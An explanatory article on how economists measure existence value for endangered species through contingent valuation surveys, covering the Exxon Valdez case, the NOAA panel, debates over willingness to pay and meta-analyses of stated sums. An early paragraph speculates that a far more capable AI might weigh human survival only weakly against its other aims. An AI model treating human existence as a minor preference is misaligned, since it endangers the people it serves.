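# Existence value, willingness to pay and scope insensitivity toward endangered species

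## How economists measure the value of things nobody buys

Existence value is the value a person places on something continuing to exist, apart from any use of it by anyone. Many people place such a value on wild species, including species they will never see. But when asked how much they would pay each year to keep one from dying out, they tend to name a sum that is small compared with what they spend on other things. A group asked about saving a few thousand animals also often names about the same amount as a group asked about saving a hundred times as many. Economists call this scope insensitivity and have argued since the 1980s about what it means.

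The argument also bears on how a future AI system might treat humans. Humans hold nearly all the power in their dealings with other species and seem to care about them a little. An AI system far more capable than humans might likewise really care about humans but give that concern little weight against its other aims. The human case can help predict whether such a system would keep humans in existence, how many, and in what condition, but only if we know what is measured by the small sums people will pay to protect species, which barely change with the number of animals saved. That depends on how economists obtain those sums.

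### Goods without a price

Suppose an oil spill along a coast kills fish and otters. The fishermen's loss is roughly the missing catch times the market price. Anglers and tourists may not pay to enter the shore, but they spend money and time getting there, and economists can estimate the value of a visit from those travel costs. All three groups lose use value, the value of using or visiting something. Someone who lives two thousand miles away and never plans to visit may also feel worse off because the otters died. That person has lost non-use value, of which existence value is the main kind. This loss is hard to measure because it doesn't change what the person buys. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) attributed the difficulty to the "faintness of the behavioral trail" in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, written to advise the US government on oil-spill damages.

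The survival of a species is also a public good. One person's satisfaction in it doesn't reduce anyone else's, and nobody can exclude the people who did not pay. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, calls non-use value the quintessential case of a pure public good for this reason. Everyone has an incentive to let others pay for a public good, so small donations to save a species are weak evidence that people place little value on it. Paul Samuelson, the economist who set out the modern theory of public goods in 1954, expected people to understate their interest even on a questionnaire.

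### What people would pay, and what they would accept

Economists have two ways of putting a person's loss or gain into money. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to obtain or keep something. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least the person would take as compensation for going without it. Write V(M, Q) for how well off someone is with income M and a quantity Q of the good, say the number of surviving cranes, and let Q₁ be larger than Q₀. Then:

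V(M − WTP, Q₁) = V(M, Q₀)

V(M + WTA, Q₀) = V(M, Q₁)

The first line describes a person who pays exactly as much for more cranes as the increase is worth to them. The second describes a person who accepts fewer cranes and receives just enough money to make up for the loss.

Whether economists should measure willingness to pay (WTP) or willingness to accept compensation (WTA) depends on who owns the thing being valued. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill polluted Prince William Sound in Alaska, which the authorities hold in trust for the American public. In *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992) therefore accepted that WTA was the correct measure of the public's loss. They asked about WTP instead because respondents tend to find the idea of selling such a place implausible, and they acknowledged that this would understate the loss.

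Willingness to pay for something (WTP) can be far lower than the compensation people would accept for losing it (WTA). *Constructing markets* (Banzhaf 2016), a history of the subject, reports early studies in which WTA was four to sixteen times WTP. Standard economics explains part of the gap. Income limits what people can pay but not what they can demand, and Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that the two figures can differ widely when money buys no good substitute for the thing lost. Psychologists add that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Some respondents probably name a huge sum just to express outrage at the offer.

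Almost all the small sums people state for wildlife come from willingness-to-pay (WTP) questions. Someone who offers $20 to save a species might well refuse a payment many times larger to let it go extinct.

### How a contingent valuation survey works

In a contingent valuation survey, researchers describe a possible change and ask people what they would pay for it, or whether they would pay a stated price. Robert Davis ran the first such study in the early 1960s, for a Harvard dissertation on recreation in the Maine woods. He asked visitors whether they would still have come if the trip had cost a certain amount more, and kept raising the figure until they said no. Carson's 2011 bibliography of contingent valuation has more than 7,500 entries from over 130 countries.

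After some general opening questions about the subject, the interviewer describes a scenario that covers the current situation, what would change, who would change it and when. The Exxon Valdez survey shows how much work this takes. People find it hard to imagine themselves back before an accident, so interviewers told them that, without action, a comparable spill would almost certainly hit Prince William Sound within ten years, and then described a programme that would prevent the harm. The questionnaire ran to 39 pages, with another 24 of maps, photographs, show cards and figures. The final sample included no Alaskan households, which kept use value almost entirely out of the answers.

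The scenario also needs a payment vehicle, meaning how the money would be collected. People have to pay a tax or a surcharge on a utility bill but can choose whether to donate, and this affects their answers. A respondent who wants the good and suspects that the survey will lead to a fundraising drive does best to promise a generous donation and later let others give. *Contingent valuation method*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes a test of this in Boulder County, Colorado. Champ and colleagues asked about paying for a new open space, and people stated significantly less when the payment was a one-off tax than when it was a voluntary gift to a trust fund.

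The interviewer then asks the valuation question. In the open-ended form, the interviewer asks for the most the respondent would pay. This produces a figure for each person who answers, but hardly anyone has had to price a landscape or a bird, and many people skip the question, say zero or name an absurd amount. In the yes-or-no form (also called dichotomous choice or the referendum format), the interviewer asks whether the respondent would pay a particular price, which the researchers vary at random across the sample. People make similar decisions when they shop and vote. They also have a reason to answer honestly if they believe that the survey may influence the government and that everyone would have to pay. Voting against a programme worth more to them than its price, or for one worth less, can then only work against their own interests.

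The answer to a yes-or-no question shows only whether a person's value lies above or below one price, so researchers need large samples. Some people also say yes because they are embarrassed to say no. Yes-or-no questions have typically produced substantially higher values than open-ended questions about the same thing, which suggests that people don't have a fixed figure in mind. The payment card is a compromise between the two formats, in which respondents pick the most they would pay from a printed list of amounts.

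Some people who refuse to pay still value the good. They may care about the birds but think the oil company should pay, dislike new taxes, or doubt that the government would do the job. Researchers call these refusals protest answers. They identify them by asking people why they refused, and often drop them before taking an average. Arrow and colleagues pointed out that once the analyst has removed the protest answers and the unrealistically high sums, the people left may be an unusually interested group that no longer represents the public.

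Averaging open-ended answers takes only addition and division. For yes-or-no answers, the researcher plots the share of people who accept each price and measures the area under the curve:

mean WTP = ∫ S(p) dp, from p = 0 upward,

where S(p) is the share who would pay at least p. Take some invented figures: 60 per cent say yes at $10, 40 per cent at $30 and 20 per cent at $60. A cautious analyst counts zero for the 40 per cent who would refuse $10, then $10 for the next fifth of the sample, $30 for the fifth after that and $60 for the last. The mean is $20. But the survey never established how far above $60 the last group would go. If its members would pay $300 each, the mean jumps to $68. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, took this problem seriously enough to recompute their means without the highest price they had offered,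 $1,000.

In the invented example, the median lies between $10 and $30 no matter how much the top fifth would pay. A few very large answers can, however, raise the mean far above the median. Cost-benefit analysis calls for the mean because it adds up everyone's value, while the median better indicates what a majority would agree to pay.

A choice experiment measures the same trade-offs less directly. Respondents choose one of several options, each combining features such as the number of species protected, the area of forest left standing and the cost to the household. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much people would pay for a little more of each feature. The OECD chapter suggests this approach for policies with several parts, which a single contingent valuation question handles poorly.

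### The Exxon Valdez and the NOAA panel

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto Bligh Reef and released about 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Far more people cared about the area than used it, so a claim for the public's loss would rest mostly on non-use value. Later that year a federal appeals court ruled, in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior*, that such losses could count towards damages if they could be measured reliably. Contingent valuation was the only method available, so billions of dollars now depended on what had been a dispute among specialists.

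The State of Alaska paid for the survey by Carson and colleagues, who put the loss at about $3 billion. Exxon paid for research into whether the method worked at all, rather than for a lower estimate of its own. Desvousges and colleagues, then at the Research Triangle Institute, did part of that research. In one of their surveys, people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, later wrote that Exxon had no influence on the topics they chose, though they knew the findings might end up in court. Exxon settled in 1991, and the researchers it had funded presented their work at a conference the next year. Banzhaf, who worked alongside Desvousges in that period, remembers the conference as infamous for its bad feeling.

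By then Congress had passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which left the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to write the rules for assessing damage from future spills. NOAA asked a panel of six, led by the Nobel laureates in economics Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, whether the method was reliable. Solow and another member, the survey researcher Howard Schuman, had earlier advised Alaska's survey team.

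The panel's answer in January 1993 was a guarded yes. It recommended interviewing people in person, having them vote yes or no on a stated cost, and measuring WTP rather than WTA. Interviewers should remind people of other things they could spend the money on and of similar undamaged places, and ask why they voted as they did. Where the design left a choice, researchers should take the option that gave the lower estimate, because the panel was convinced that hypothetical questions inflate WTP. It would consider a survey unreliable if the answers varied too little with the scale of the damage. A study that followed these guidelines could be "the starting point of a judicial process", with judges and juries free to argue for a higher or lower figure.

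The panel also reported that when market researchers ask people about products that do not exist yet, the surveys estimate relative demand better than absolute demand. If the same is true for wildlife, the crudeness of surveys more easily explains why the amounts people say they would pay are so large than why those amounts barely rise with the number of animals saved.

Courts have been less receptive to contingent valuation than the panel was. *Legal obstacles for contingent valuation methods* (2017), a chapter from the law firm Arnold & Porter, argues that they have not accepted the method and are unlikely to. Economists disagree about it. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, called it hopeless, arguing that respondents make up their answers as they go, and said it should have no weight in public decisions. Carson, who had led Alaska's study, argued in the same journal issue that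 good surveys yield reliable values and that the alternative is to value the public's concern at zero. Practitioners still use the method, and the OECD chapter refers them to newer guidance that Johnston and colleagues published in 2017.

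## What existence value means

The Exxon Valdez survey put a price on a loss that most economists of the 1950s would not have considered economic. They saw economics as the study of material welfare, so they valued a river for power, shipping and flood control. In *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) reviewed work on water projects since the 1930s and found that economists had mentioned the ruin of natural places only in passing, as an "extra-economic" matter.

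In 1958 John Krutilla, an economist at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, and Otto Eckstein compared rival plans for damming the Snake River at Hells Canyon. They treated the beauty of the wilderness as separate from economic efficiency and left it out of their calculations. Nine years later, in *Conservation Reconsidered*, Krutilla (1967) argued that it belonged in them.

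### Krutilla's argument

Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, interprets the article as a way out of an old American dispute between conservation and preservation. Gifford Pinchot, an early head of the US forest service, stood for conservation, by which he meant managing nature for human use. John Muir, who founded the Sierra Club, wanted to preserve wild places for their own sake. Asked what rattlesnakes were good for, he answered that "they are good for themselves". The two men fought for years over Hetch Hetchy, a valley in Yosemite that San Francisco wanted to dam for its water. Pinchot admitted that the wild valley was appealing but gave such feelings no weight in the public decision, and the city built the dam.

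The ecologist Aldo Leopold thought economics could never properly account for the value of wildlife. He complained that people who loved a useless species had to "invent subterfuges" to make it look useful, as when ornithologists defended songbirds on shaky evidence that insects would otherwise eat us up. Krutilla admired Leopold but concluded that songbirds already have economic value if people love them. By the same reasoning, the opportunity cost of building a dam is whatever the undammed river was worth to the people who cared about it.

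Krutilla described that cost as a loss of real income. A worker whose wage stays the same while the price of bread doubles has lost real income, because the wage buys less of what the worker wants. In the same way, Krutilla argued, the survival of a scenic wonder or a fragile ecosystem is "a significant part of the real income of many individuals". If it is destroyed, they are poorer even though they have as much money as before. He had in mind members of groups like the Sierra Club, to whom the loss of a species "causes acute distress". The original claim was therefore that extinction reduces some people's welfare, and that economists should count this loss.

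Krutilla also gave reasons for expecting the loss to grow. New technology keeps providing substitutes for timber, ore and hydropower, but nobody can manufacture another wild canyon. Destroying one is also irreversible, so keeping the choice open has some value. And because nature is a public good, markets will preserve too little of it. Majority rule doesn't solve the problem either. In a magazine piece from the same year, Krutilla (1967) pointed out that if the majority wins every decision about every river, the minority eventually has no wild rivers left. He wanted public agencies to weigh tastes by how many people held them and how strongly.

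When Krutilla and his colleagues studied Hells Canyon again, they found that the untouched canyon would have to be worth between $52,000 and $147,000 in the first year to justify not building another dam. On the best estimates, recreation alone was worth more than that, so they could recommend preservation without estimating existence value.

### From a remark to a category

Analysts could also ask how large existence value would have to be to justify preservation, without measuring it. *Natural Resource Damages*, a law article on the Ohio ruling, gives the example of a ski development that would bring in $10 million on land that provides $3 million in recreation if left untouched. Officials would need only to decide whether everything else about the wilderness is worth at least $7 million.

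In 1974 Alan Randall, Berry Ives and Clyde Eastman showed people photographs of the views they would have if a power plant cut its pollution, and asked what cleaner air was worth to them. Banzhaf treats this as an early attempt to measure non-use value. After that, non-use value gave economists a reason to run surveys, and they relied on the surveys to estimate it.

Researchers did not agree on what their estimates of existence value measured. In *Existence Value, Welfare and Altruism*, Aldred (1994) listed seven works that seemed to include the pleasure of knowing that other people use a place, and seven that left it out. He often had to infer the definition from the survey question because the researchers had not given one. Randall included this pleasure in 1983 but by 1988 insisted that existence value must arise "independently of any kind of use, even vicarious".

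Randall's later view is the clearer one. Suppose a species of crab lives on an island that nobody will ever visit, film or study. A person's existence value for the crab is the sum E that satisfies

V(M − E, the crab survives unused) = V(M, the crab dies out),

where V is again how well the person's preferences are met and M is their income. Removing all the users from the example also removes several motives that people confuse with existence value:

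- Bequest value is what someone would pay so that later generations can use the thing. With no visitors, ever, there is nothing to bequeath. One could say that our grandchildren will be glad to know that *their* grandchildren will have the crab, but as Aldred points out, this only pushes the question down the generations.
- Altruism toward users is what someone would pay so that other people alive today can enjoy the thing. It disappears from the island too.
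- Indirect use, such as watching wildlife films, is still use. It also tells us little about survival, since the films outlast the species.

Intrinsic value is the value a thing has whether or not anyone cares about it or would pay for it, and Muir claimed it for the rattlesnake. Existence value depends on people caring, so a species that nobody has thought about could have great intrinsic value and no existence value. Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson, in their 1989 handbook on surveys, went further and held that the two ideas are incompatible, since in economics a thing has value only if somebody would give something up for it. Aldred replies persuasively that a person can believe the snake's life is valuable to the snake and pay to protect it for that reason.

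### Three hard cases

A beetle species that no scientist has yet described has no existence value of its own, because nobody can want that particular species to survive. People may still value what Krutilla called the "mere existence" of biological variety, and the beetle then matters as a small part of that variety. If an entomologist names it and a newspaper prints its picture, it may acquire existence value of its own without any change in the beetle itself.

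Someone who pays to save cranes wants living cranes, and that preference can go unmet without their knowing. Suppose a government saved money by letting the cranes die and announcing that they were thriving. Someone who had paid to save them would say that the government had cheated them. Yet if existence value is the pleasure of knowing that a species exists, nobody loses anything as long as the extinction stays secret.

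Finally, some people dislike wolves and would feel safer without them, but still think wolves should survive. What they would pay to protect wolves counts as existence value, even though the wolves make their lives worse. Aldred gives the example of someone who wants a place preserved because this will harm a person they hate. A survey would also record what this person would pay, even though the amount has nothing to do with the value of the place and they would no longer be willing to pay it if their enemy moved away.

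### Welfare or moral judgement?

The wolf case divides economists. In 1977, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If you try to stop torture because hearing about it makes you miserable, you act from sympathy, and you gain if you succeed. If you try to stop it because you think it is wrong, even though you expect to end up worse off than if you had done nothing, you act from commitment.

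David Brookshire, Larry Eubanks and Cindy Sorg used this distinction in 1986 to argue against counting some of the sums people state. As Aldred reconstructs it, their argument runs:

1. People sometimes choose what they think right over what would be best for them.
2. Cost-benefit analysis assumes that people choose what they prefer, and that what they prefer makes them better off.
3. So some stated payments have no place in cost-benefit analysis.

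Mitchell and Carson disputed the first premise. They argued that people who follow their consciences get satisfaction from doing so, and that their choices are therefore self-interested. Aldred replied that acting ethically need not involve a sacrifice, and that the absence of a sacrifice doesn't make the motive selfish. If welfare is defined as whatever a person chooses, the claim that people pursue their own welfare is merely true by definition.

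Aldred accepts the first premise but disputes the second. Economists define efficiency by people's preferences, and a moral preference is still a preference. If analysts excluded every payment that failed to make the payer better off, they would also have to exclude many payments for ordinary use, since people often buy things that do them no good. He therefore redefines existence value as the value a person assigns to a thing beyond any effect its survival has on that person's own welfare. Under this definition, the pleasure of knowing that cranes exist is a use value, and existence value includes only the commitment.

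This definition is tidy, but a survey cannot easily separate the part of a $20 answer that reflects pleasure from the part that reflects principle. Aldred also concedes that existence value, as he defines it, does not measure how much better off anyone is. An official would therefore have good reason to disregard it if the aim is to maximise welfare, but not if it is to respect people's considered choices.

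Aldred also thinks his definition helps explain why people demand so much more to give up a species than they would pay to keep it. Someone who gives £100 to famine relief has not agreed that £100 would make up for letting the victims starve, because the victims bear the loss. He suggests that asking for compensation may be incoherent where a species has only existence value. That goes too far, because a committed conservationist might accept a large payment for the loss of one species in order to save three others.

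### People who will not trade

Some people reject the exchange altogether. In *Measuring the Existence Value of Wildlife*, Stevens, Echeverria and colleagues (1991) asked about wild species in New England. Aldred reports that 79 per cent of respondents agreed that all wildlife has a right to live, whatever its benefit or harm to people, yet most refused to pay anything in the hypothetical valuation.

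Clive Spash and Nick Hanley argued in 1995 that some people have lexicographic preferences about biodiversity. Such a person ranks outcomes first by whether species survive, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, and considers money only to break ties. No sum would compensate them for an extinction, so their willingness to accept has no finite value, and their willingness to pay to prevent one would be everything they could spare.

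Refusing to pay is therefore odd evidence of a lexicographic preference. It fits better with the view that rights are not for sale and that whoever threatens the species should bear the cost. Respondents may also have endorsed a noble statement simply because agreeing with it was free. The New England figures don't show which explanation is right, but they do show the danger of dropping protest answers, since this may exclude the people with the strongest moral views. Stevens, More and Glass (1994) questioned the same people again in *Interpretation and Temporal Stability of CV Bids for Wildlife Existence* and found that existence values may be fairly stable over time. Stable answers may still not measure what researchers intended, and the paper warned that researchers may often misinterpret them.

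### Counting the same benefit twice

Counting people's altruism toward other users can make a harmful project seem worthwhile. Suppose that protecting a marsh would cost Ben $100 and give him $80 worth of birdwatching. Ann never goes there, but she values each dollar of benefit to Ben at 50 cents, so she would pay $40 for his birdwatching. If we add her $40 to his $80, the project's benefits seem to exceed its costs, $120 to $100. Yet Ben ends up $20 worse off, and Ann is worse off too because she cares about him. The calculation is wrong because it includes her concern for his benefits but not for his costs.

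The objection is weaker if Ann wants Ben to spend time among birds whether he likes it or not, because her $40 then reflects something that his own valuation leaves out. It doesn't apply to existence value in the strict sense, where Ann cares about the birds themselves, because the analyst hasn't already counted benefits to the birds.

Opponents of using existence value in regulatory analysis argue that people have views about everything, including whether logging towns should survive and whether governments should regulate at all. If an analyst counts what some people would pay for an owl they will never see, it seems arbitrary to ignore what others would pay to keep a distant sawmill open. These opponents think elections and legislatures should settle such disagreements, and that measuring them in dollars gives more say to people with more money.

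David Dana, a law professor, defends the practice in *Existence Value and Federal Preservation Regulation*. He argues that some Americans lose well-being when a natural place in another state disappears, and that federal rules preventing this can raise total welfare, just as rules against drifting pollution can. His argument works against the complaint only where people actually lose welfare. It doesn't cover someone who dislikes wolves but wants them to survive, whom Aldred would count because the preference is their own. A consistent defender can agree to count the sawmill too. The worry about rich people's money remains, but it applies to every use of willingness to pay.

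### What happens when the price changes

These distinctions affect what we can expect from a weak other-regarding preference, meaning a real concern for others that carries little weight against a person's other aims. Three neighbours might each be willing to pay $20 a year to keep a species of crane alive.

Ruth likes knowing that cranes exist, as a matter of taste. If the cost rises to $60, she will probably spend the money on something else she enjoys. She might also settle for a captive pair, and a convincing false report that they exist would please her just as much as a true one.

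Daniel thinks it would be wrong to let the cranes die out. He may keep paying even if the cost rises to $60, because he never saw the money as buying his own pleasure. But if he thinks his duty is to pay a fair share, he may stop at $20 even if the cranes need more. If the cost falls to $2, he can fulfill his duty by paying that.

Maya cares how the cranes themselves fare. When helping them gets cheaper, she has a reason to help more of them, but whether she spends more in total depends on how quickly her concern fades with each additional crane. She also minds if they are starving or caged, while Daniel may not if his duty is only to prevent extinction. If her concern is weak, she will still give them up at a high enough price. A survey about one crane population at one price would record $20 for each of the three.

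## How much people say they would pay to protect a species

The $20 a year that Ruth, Daniel and Maya would each pay for their cranes is an ordinary amount. *Economic Benefits of Rare and Endangered Species* (Loomis and White, 1996) compared surveys covering 18 species in the United States. Households said they would pay from $6 a year for fish such as the striped shiner, a kind of minnow, to $95 a year for the northern spotted owl.

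The examples in the table range from well-loved animals to obscure ones. *The total economic value of threatened, endangered and rare species* (Richardson and Loomis, 2009) collected the American figures and converted them to 2006 dollars. The Australian figures come from a survey by Kerstin Zander and colleagues, which a co-author described in *The public's valuation of threatened species protection* (Pannell Discussions, 2022).

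| Animal | Place and year | Stated sum | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback whale | Hawaii, US, 1986 | $240 | Single |
| Bald eagle | Wisconsin, US, 1984 | $21 | Annual |
| Numbat, a striped marsupial | Australia, published 2022 | A$129 | Annual |
| Silvery minnow | New Mexico, US, 1995 | $38 | Annual |
| Riverside fairy shrimp | California, US, 2001 | $28 | Annual |
| Striped shiner | Wisconsin, US, 1984 | $8 | Annual |
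| Boggomoss snail | Australia, published 2022 | A$7 | Annual |

The eagle and shiner figures are the most comparable because they come from the same survey. The two Australian figures are the extremes across several statistical techniques, so they may exaggerate the gap between the numbat and the snail. The median willingness to pay for the 12 Australian species was A$60 a year to move a species from almost certain extinction to a low risk of extinction over 20 years.

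The median American household had an income of about $48,000 in 2006. The $21 for the eagle is 0.04 per cent of that, and the $8 for the shiner is less than 0.02 per cent. The share can be larger in poorer countries. Tuan and Lindhjem (2008), in *Meta-analysis of nature conservation values in Asia & Oceania*, compared 16 studies of endangered animals. The average sum was $73 a year, or 0.6 per cent of the average household income of $11,700, but most of those surveys asked for monthly payments, which tend to produce a higher yearly total.

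### Explaining the differences

A meta-analysis treats each published estimate as a data point and looks for features of the animal, the survey and the respondents that go with higher or lower sums. Most of the analyses for endangered species fit an equation like this:

ln WTP = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

Many of the x's are yes-or-no features, such as whether respondents were visiting the place where the animal lives (1 if they were, 0 if not). Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the sum, having a feature with coefficient b multiplies the sum itself by eᵇ. A coefficient of 1 nearly triples the sum, and a coefficient of −1 cuts it by almost two-thirds.

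Loomis and White analysed 38 estimates from 20 studies. In the version of their model where each factor adds a fixed dollar amount, households would pay about $50 more for marine mammals and $33 more for birds than for land mammals. Richardson and Loomis expanded the sample to 67 estimates from 31 American studies, and their preferred equations explained about 70 per cent of the variation. Tuan and Lindhjem explained 81 per cent of the variation in 124 estimates, which is less impressive because they fitted eleven explanatory variables to estimates from only 16 studies. When they widened the data to 550 estimates for all kinds of nature conservation, they explained only 16 per cent.

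Two later analyses covered more of the world. *Deriving a Benefit Transfer Function for Threatened and Endangered Species* (Amuakwa-Mensah and colleagues, 2018) used about 85 estimates from 52 studies in rich and poor countries. *The worth of wildlife* (Subroy, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2019) used 109 estimates from 47 studies in 19 countries and gave more weight to the more precise estimates.

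These five analyses don't isolate existence value, because many of the sums include the value of watching, hunting or eating the animal. Richardson and Loomis found that households would pay about $39 less for species with only non-use value. Nobel, Lizin and colleagues (2020), in *Are biodiversity losses valued differently when they are caused by human activities?*, kept only estimates of non-use value, which is what people would pay for something without expecting to use it. They had 159 estimates from 62 publications, most of which concerned habitats. They predicted that people would pay between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent of GDP per person each year to avoid a loss of biodiversity caused by humans. They predicted about half as much for losses with other causes, but only 17 of their estimates concerned purely non-human threats such as hurricanes and disease.

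### Charisma and danger

Economists call a species charismatic if people find it instantly appealing. Most are large vertebrates, such as pandas, elephants and whales. Subroy and colleagues found an average of $572 per household for charismatic species and $106 for the rest. The researchers converted yearly payments into one-off totals of the same present value, so these figures look large beside those in the table. At 5 per cent interest, $20 a year for ever is worth $400 today, close to the $414 they found across all species.

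Other analyses found an effect in the same direction but of different sizes. In Tuan and Lindhjem's data, people said they would pay nearly five times as much for mammals as for animals that were neither mammals nor turtles. For turtles, people would pay about 60 per cent less than for those other animals, which Tuan and Lindhjem found puzzling. Richardson and Loomis reported that charisma raised the sum by 115 to 180 per cent, but only in their reduced logarithmic equations. Charisma made no significant difference when they included all the variables, partly because they classed most of the other animals in their sample as charismatic, but no fish. This left few cases for separating the effect of being unappealing from the effect of being a fish.

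Amuakwa-Mensah and colleagues tried to separate charisma from danger. They distinguished endangered species, which are at risk of extinction now, from threatened ones, which are at somewhat less risk. Their comparison group was threatened animals with little charisma. Other things being equal, the sums for the other groups were higher by these factors:

- threatened and charismatic: 1.9
- endangered and charismatic: 2.0
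- endangered with little charisma: 3.0

The paper concludes that people pay more as charisma and danger of extinction increase. Its coefficients support only the narrower claim that either charisma or serious danger goes with a higher sum, with no sign that the two together raise it further. Even this depends heavily on the comparison group, which contains just four animals: a whitefish, a New Zealand freshwater fish, a giant earthworm and the water vole. If people happened to name unusually low sums for one or two of them, every other group would look valuable by comparison. The classification is also debatable, since it counts Atlantic salmon and two breeds of Italian cattle as charismatic.

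The other evidence on whether people would pay more to protect species at greater risk is also mixed. Subroy and colleagues found that people said they would pay significantly more for threatened species. Richardson and Loomis found no significant difference between endangered and threatened species in the half of their sample where the survey had stated the level of risk.

Nobel and colleagues found no significant difference in willingness to pay between groups of animals, and wondered whether ordinary respondents can tell one kind of biodiversity from another. But only 34 of their estimates concerned a particular group of animals, and only ten concerned mammals, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

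A single survey avoids many of these problems because the same people value several animals at once. Gunawardena, Burton and colleagues (2020), in *Valuing multiple threatened species and ecological communities in Australia*, ran choice experiments with about 1,000 people in each of three surveys. Respondents were willing to pay A$46 a year for the numbat, the animal emblem of Western Australia, and A$54 for the great desert skink, a lizard, even though the skink had been in less danger to begin with. In Zander's survey, at least 69 per cent of respondents supported paying to save a snail, a skink, a small fish or a rat, compared with 75 per cent across all the species. A species' charisma seems to affect how much people offer more than whether they offer anything.

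An apparent preference for a charismatic species can also have other causes. In *Using non-market valuation and cost-benefit analysis to prioritise introduced predator control strategies*, Subroy (2020) asked people in Western Australia about two small marsupials, the numbat and the woylie. They would pay A$0.66 a year for each extra numbat and A$0.03 for each extra woylie. Familiarity is one explanation, since about 90 per cent had heard of the numbat and only half had heard of the woylie. But respondents may instead have been thinking about proportional increases. The existing populations were 100 numbats and 2,500 woylies, so at those rates doubling the numbats is worth A$66 a year and doubling the woylies is worth A$75.

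### Who pays, and how

Among the most stable results in the field is that visitors to an animal's habitat offer more to protect it than other people do, presumably because they also hope to see it. Richardson and Loomis's logarithmic equations imply that visitors offer about three and a half times as much. Amuakwa-Mensah and colleagues found that residents offered 60 per cent less than visitors.

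People also don't adjust their answers enough for how often they would pay. Richardson and Loomis found that single payments were only about $50 higher than annual ones. In the equations of Nobel and colleagues, an annual payment was between a third and a little over half of a single payment, so four years of annual payments would total more than the single payment. Amuakwa-Mensah and colleagues found that monthly sums were about a quarter of annual ones, so twelve monthly payments would total about three times the annual sum. Comparing any two figures therefore requires checking their payment schedules first.

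Subroy and colleagues found that colour photographs of the animal had no significant effect on the sums people offered. They also found no significant difference between developed and developing countries, whereas Amuakwa-Mensah and colleagues found that people in developing countries offered 56 per cent less. Results for income also differ, although most of the analyses suggest that the sums rise more slowly than income.

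It is unclear whether people have come to value species more over time. Richardson and Loomis concluded that Americans had, because the amounts people said they would pay rose by about 8 per cent a year after inflation. But many of the newer studies were about salmon, and one choice experiment on Washington's fish produced amounts around $200 higher than the other studies. Richardson and Loomis adjusted for that experiment, but with only 31 studies it is hard to separate a change in public opinion from a change in what economists chose to ask. Tuan and Lindhjem also found a rise in their species data. Nobel and colleagues found no trend, and two earlier analyses they reviewed found a decline.

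The equations give only a rough estimate for any particular animal. Richardson and Loomis's equation was off by an average of 34 per cent for annual payments and 45 per cent for single ones, even when they tested it on the studies they had used to build it. Subroy and colleagues reported an average error of 48 per cent for studies they had left out when building theirs.

### Missing species and missing answers

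Economists have mostly studied animals that people like. Of the 92 species valuations that Amuakwa-Mensah and colleagues reviewed, 37 were for mammals and only four for invertebrates. *A review of non-market valuation studies of threatened species and ecological communities* (Pandit, Subroy and colleagues, 2017) examined 76 papers and found large gaps in the research on reptiles, plants and insects. An average across the studies therefore represents popular animals better than a typical species at risk, which is more likely to be a plant or a snail. If the difference between $572 and $106 is even roughly right, using the overall average for an obscure species would overstate its value several times over.

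Survey quality is another problem. David Pannell, a co-author of the paper, complained in a Pannell Discussions blog post, also titled *The worth of wildlife* (2019), that many researchers asked people about "protecting" a species without explaining from what, or how well. A surprising number never told people how likely the species was to die out if nobody paid. The team had to leave many studies out.

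Journals may also prefer striking results. In Nobel and colleagues' data, willingness to pay averaged $129 in peer-reviewed publications and $39 elsewhere. They found no significant difference after adjusting for other features of the studies, but only seven of their estimates came from outside journals. With so few, the test could have failed to detect a difference even if published estimates were six times as high as unpublished ones, or less than half as high. Tuan and Lindhjem's wider dataset allows a better test because nearly half of its estimates came from journals. Its published estimates were, if anything, slightly lower than the unpublished ones, so publication bias is probably not the main reason that people appear willing to pay.

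Nobel and colleagues also left out three publications that reported negative average values, reasoning that respondents were probably defending their use of the land. Many surveys cannot record a value below zero. Someone who would pay to be rid of wolves is then recorded as valuing them at zero, which makes the average too high.

### Why the sums do not add up

Brown and Shogren (1998), in *Economics of the Endangered Species Act*, counted nearly 1,000 species on the American list of protected species. Richardson and Loomis give average annual sums for 17 species or groups of species, and the median of those averages is $36. Multiplying the two gives:

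1,000 species × $36 = $36,000 per household per year

That total is three-quarters of the median household's income in 2006. Most listed species are less appealing than eagles and whales, but even at the striped shiner's $8 per species, the total would be $8,000 a year, or a sixth of income. Ordinary households are very unlikely to pay this much, and the survey respondents never said they would.

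Each of them answered a question about one species, with the rest of their budget intact and no other rescue on offer. The value of a whole list has to take the species in some order:

WTP(all n) = WTP(1) + WTP(2, given 1) + … + WTP(n, given the other n − 1)

Adding up the results of single-species surveys treats each species as if it were the first one a household paid to protect. A household that has already paid for 50 species has less money left and may have satisfied most of its wish to prevent extinctions. A second rare owl can also seem less urgent once the first is safe. The order matters too, because the species that comes last gets the smallest sum, even if people would have offered the most for it on its own.

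In one project, Gunawardena and colleagues asked some questions about extra protection for three species and others about extra protection for five. People would pay about the same total in both cases, so the amount per species was about two-thirds higher in the group of three. In a further survey that covered eight species at once, the amounts per species were mostly lower still, though less consistent. The researchers suspected that people were judging some kind of average improvement across the species they saw.

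The researchers published the midpoint of the three-species and five-species results as their best estimate for each animal, and warned against adding up amounts from single-species studies. The midpoint is a reasonable compromise for a small project, but there is no particular reason to think it is right for a national programme, given that Australia has more than 1,700 threatened species and ecological communities.

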